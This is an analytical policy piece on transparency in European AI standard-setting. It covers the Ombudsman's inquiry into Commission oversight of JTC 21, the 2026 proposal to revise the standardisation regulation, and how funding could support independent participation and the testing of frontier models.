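Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 and made four requests, which the Commission answered in a reply dated 12 February 2026.

| What the campaigners wanted | What the Commission replied |
|---|---|
| Publish the experts' affiliations | The platform shows only which national body appointed each expert |
| Make consultants declare their interests and clients | Rules modelled on those for expert groups would not suit standard-setting |
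| Publish minutes and working documents | They are not EU law, and disclosure would cause commercial harm |
| Balance the interests represented | Inclusiveness is already a priority, and the EU funds it |

When the Ombudsman opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025, she sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. She noted that the standards bodies would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it, which the Ombudsman found hard to reconcile with the case law.

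The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete, and accepted that it had to monitor the work in detail and check the result. It said it could not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard followed the correct procedure and matched the law. It also listed improvements made since the 2016 ruling, such as citing standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. The list included a handbook on standardisation, although the version the Commission cites dates from 2015.

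By April 2026 the Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts to include more people. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss what legal tools the Commission had to make the standards bodies more transparent.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Two days later, she announced the outcome as a request for more transparency.

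The outcome is a partial defence of the Commission, and it is fairly credible because the Ombudsman could inspect documents that the campaigners could not. It also supports the principle of openness, but gives the campaigners no right to see anything. The Ombudsman's decisions are not binding, and a suggestion is weaker than the formal recommendation she can make when she finds maladministration.

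The suggestions may have more effect on frontier models than on the standards for high-risk systems already under way, because the Commission has not yet requested a standard for frontier models. It could try to include conditions in that request, such as publishing the experts' employers and meeting summaries. The current AI request requires CEN and CENELEC to report to the Commission on how they involve different stakeholders. The two bodies could refuse a request with stricter conditions, so the Commission would have to negotiate, but it would have more leverage before the work starts than halfway through.

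The review of finished standards would be harder to repeat. Officials can judge a standard on human oversight, for example, by comparing its wording with the Act. To judge whether a test finds dangerous capabilities, they need to run it on models whose abilities they already understand. The AI Office has technical staff and can obtain access to models for its own evaluations, but developers might dispute its right to use that access for a different purpose, such as checking a draft standard.

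### The proposal of 7 October 2026

The Commission has proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012, the law that governs European standard-setting. The table's right-hand column is based on EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

| Subject | Current position | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Standards bodies must encourage and facilitate it | Stronger duties on European and national bodies to ensure it, plus transparency and accountability requirements |
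| Deadlines | The Commission sets them in each request | Clearer deadlines for requested standards |
| Common specifications | Individual laws, such as the AI Act, set the conditions | Clearer rules for using them as a "targeted fallback" |
| Reading a cited standard | Free on request since the 2024 ruling | Free in dedicated repositories |
| Outside technical specifications | Mainly a role in public purchasing of IT | Wider use, under conditions and safeguards |
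| Unfinished work | No presumption of conformity | Interim texts could support conformity |

The participation duties are promising because they would also apply to national bodies, where civil society is often weakest. The benefit depends on what "effective participation" requires. A national body could comply just by inviting a consumer group that cannot afford to come, unless the law also required it to waive fees or explain publicly why a committee had no independent members. There are few independent experts on frontier models, and even a generous rule could not increase their number, but it could stop fees from excluding them.

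The Commission estimates that its changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. But the first AI Act standard took less than three and a half years from request to citation, so if the Commission's estimate covers the same stages, that standard was already faster than the new average would be. Four years would still be too slow for tests of frontier models.

Deadlines alone don't solve this, as CEN and CENELEC have already missed two for the AI Act. Pressure to finish can also give more influence to a company that arrives with a complete draft, because a committee with three months left is unlikely to discard that draft and write its own.

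A missed deadline would matter more if the Commission then wrote common specifications itself. A company that stalled the committee would risk a text it had less chance to shape. But for frontier models, the threat is only credible if the Commission can write a good test without the developers' help. It could perhaps start from the code of practice and the AI Office's own evaluations, which would make the threat more credible than it was for high-risk systems.

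Most of the available reactions predate the proposal and concern the reform in general. CEN and CENELEC supported revising the standardisation law in parallel with EU product rules (*European Product Act*). The federation of German industry (BDI) wanted to preserve the strengths of the current system and make targeted improvements (*Revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European Standardisation*, 2025).

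KAN, which represents occupational safety interests in German standard-setting, also wanted the system to keep its "proven basic principles". It had already criticised common specifications in 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. Its caution shows that the dispute isn't simply between industry and the public. A safety group with an established place in the committees may have more influence there than over a text the Commission drafts.

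The Commission had also consulted businesses, industry associations and standards organisations again before completing its impact assessment in May 2026, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. KAN does not list consumer groups or trade unions among those consulted, though they may have had other chances to respond.

OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal on the day it appeared. It said that open-source organisations would benefit significantly and that it would support Parliament and the Council in turning the proposal into law (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Both institutions still have to agree on the text, so all these groups can seek changes.

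### A shorter route for industry consortia?

The wider use of outside specifications could let a group of companies bypass much of the standards process. The Commission would also let other standards organisations contribute technical work where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Almost any standard for frontier models would meet both conditions, so this exception could easily become the normal route for them.

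Suppose the developers' own Frontier Model Forum published a method for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. In the usual process, the method would be one contribution to JTC 21, and others could challenge it at every stage up to the vote. If the Commission could recognise the Forum's text directly, the developers would have made the main choices among themselves before anyone else became involved.

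Whether this could happen depends on the conditions. The 2012 regulation already requires an open, consensus-based and transparent process for IT specifications in public purchasing. A forum in which only developers decide would probably fail a similar test. A looser condition, such as proof that the text is technically sound and widely used, would suit the developers well, because they can make a method widely used by adopting it.

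A specification's legal effect also matters. One that a company may cite as one piece of evidence gives its authors much less power than one that carries a presumption of conformity. If an unfinished standard gave companies legal protection, they could rely on it before the public enquiry had exposed its faults.

The change could also help people outside industry. An independent evaluator or a university could write a better test than JTC 21's and get it recognised without spending years in national committees, so blocking every outside text would be a mistake. A reasonable compromise would require a public comment period and a trial by a laboratory with no ties to the authors before the Commission recognises any specification. The trial would matter most for frontier models, because few commenters could run the test themselves.

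### What grants can pay for

The EU's grants to the four officially recognised groups for consumers, the environment, workers and small businesses average about €4.2 million a year in total, and there is decent evidence that the money supports participation. Their EU funding rose between 2015 and 2023, and so did their involvement in technical committees. But the workload grew too as more laws came to rely on standards, and the groups might have taken on some of the extra work anyway. A grant also doesn't guarantee involvement in AI standards. The environmental coalition ECOS seems only to monitor the work, while Equinet, 5Rights and Algorithm Audit, which are not among the four, take an active part.

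There is much less evidence that funding changes the standards. The Commission cites counts of activities, such as taking part in meetings, rather than comparisons of drafts. The best sign of an effect is that Small Business Standards leads the working group behind the first finished AI standard. This gives it some control over the agenda, but small businesses don't always want the same thing as consumers.

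Researchers could compare the clauses that funded groups asked for with successive drafts, but they would need the confidential working documents. Klüver's results on EU lobbying suggest that a small grant will work best when the group receiving it has allies.

The groups also face problems that a larger grant would only partly solve. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system lists long and costly procedures, the way standards bodies govern themselves and a lack of skills. The groups still struggle to contribute to international standards, and they say patchy participation at national level weakens their influence in Europe. An expert from the consumer group ANEC may win an argument in JTC 21 but lose the vote because few national committees had a consumer representative to explain the argument.

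A grant could pay a specialist to attend every meeting on frontier AI standards, but it could not give that specialist a frontier model to test. If a developer's engineer said that a proposed test took six months and produced too many false alarms, the specialist could only ask for evidence. Funding would therefore do more good if it also paid independent laboratories to try out proposed tests. The laboratories could start with models that anyone can download, which would be enough to check how long a test takes and whether two teams get the same result. Checking whether the test works on the most capable models would still require their developers' cooperation or a regulator willing to insist on access.
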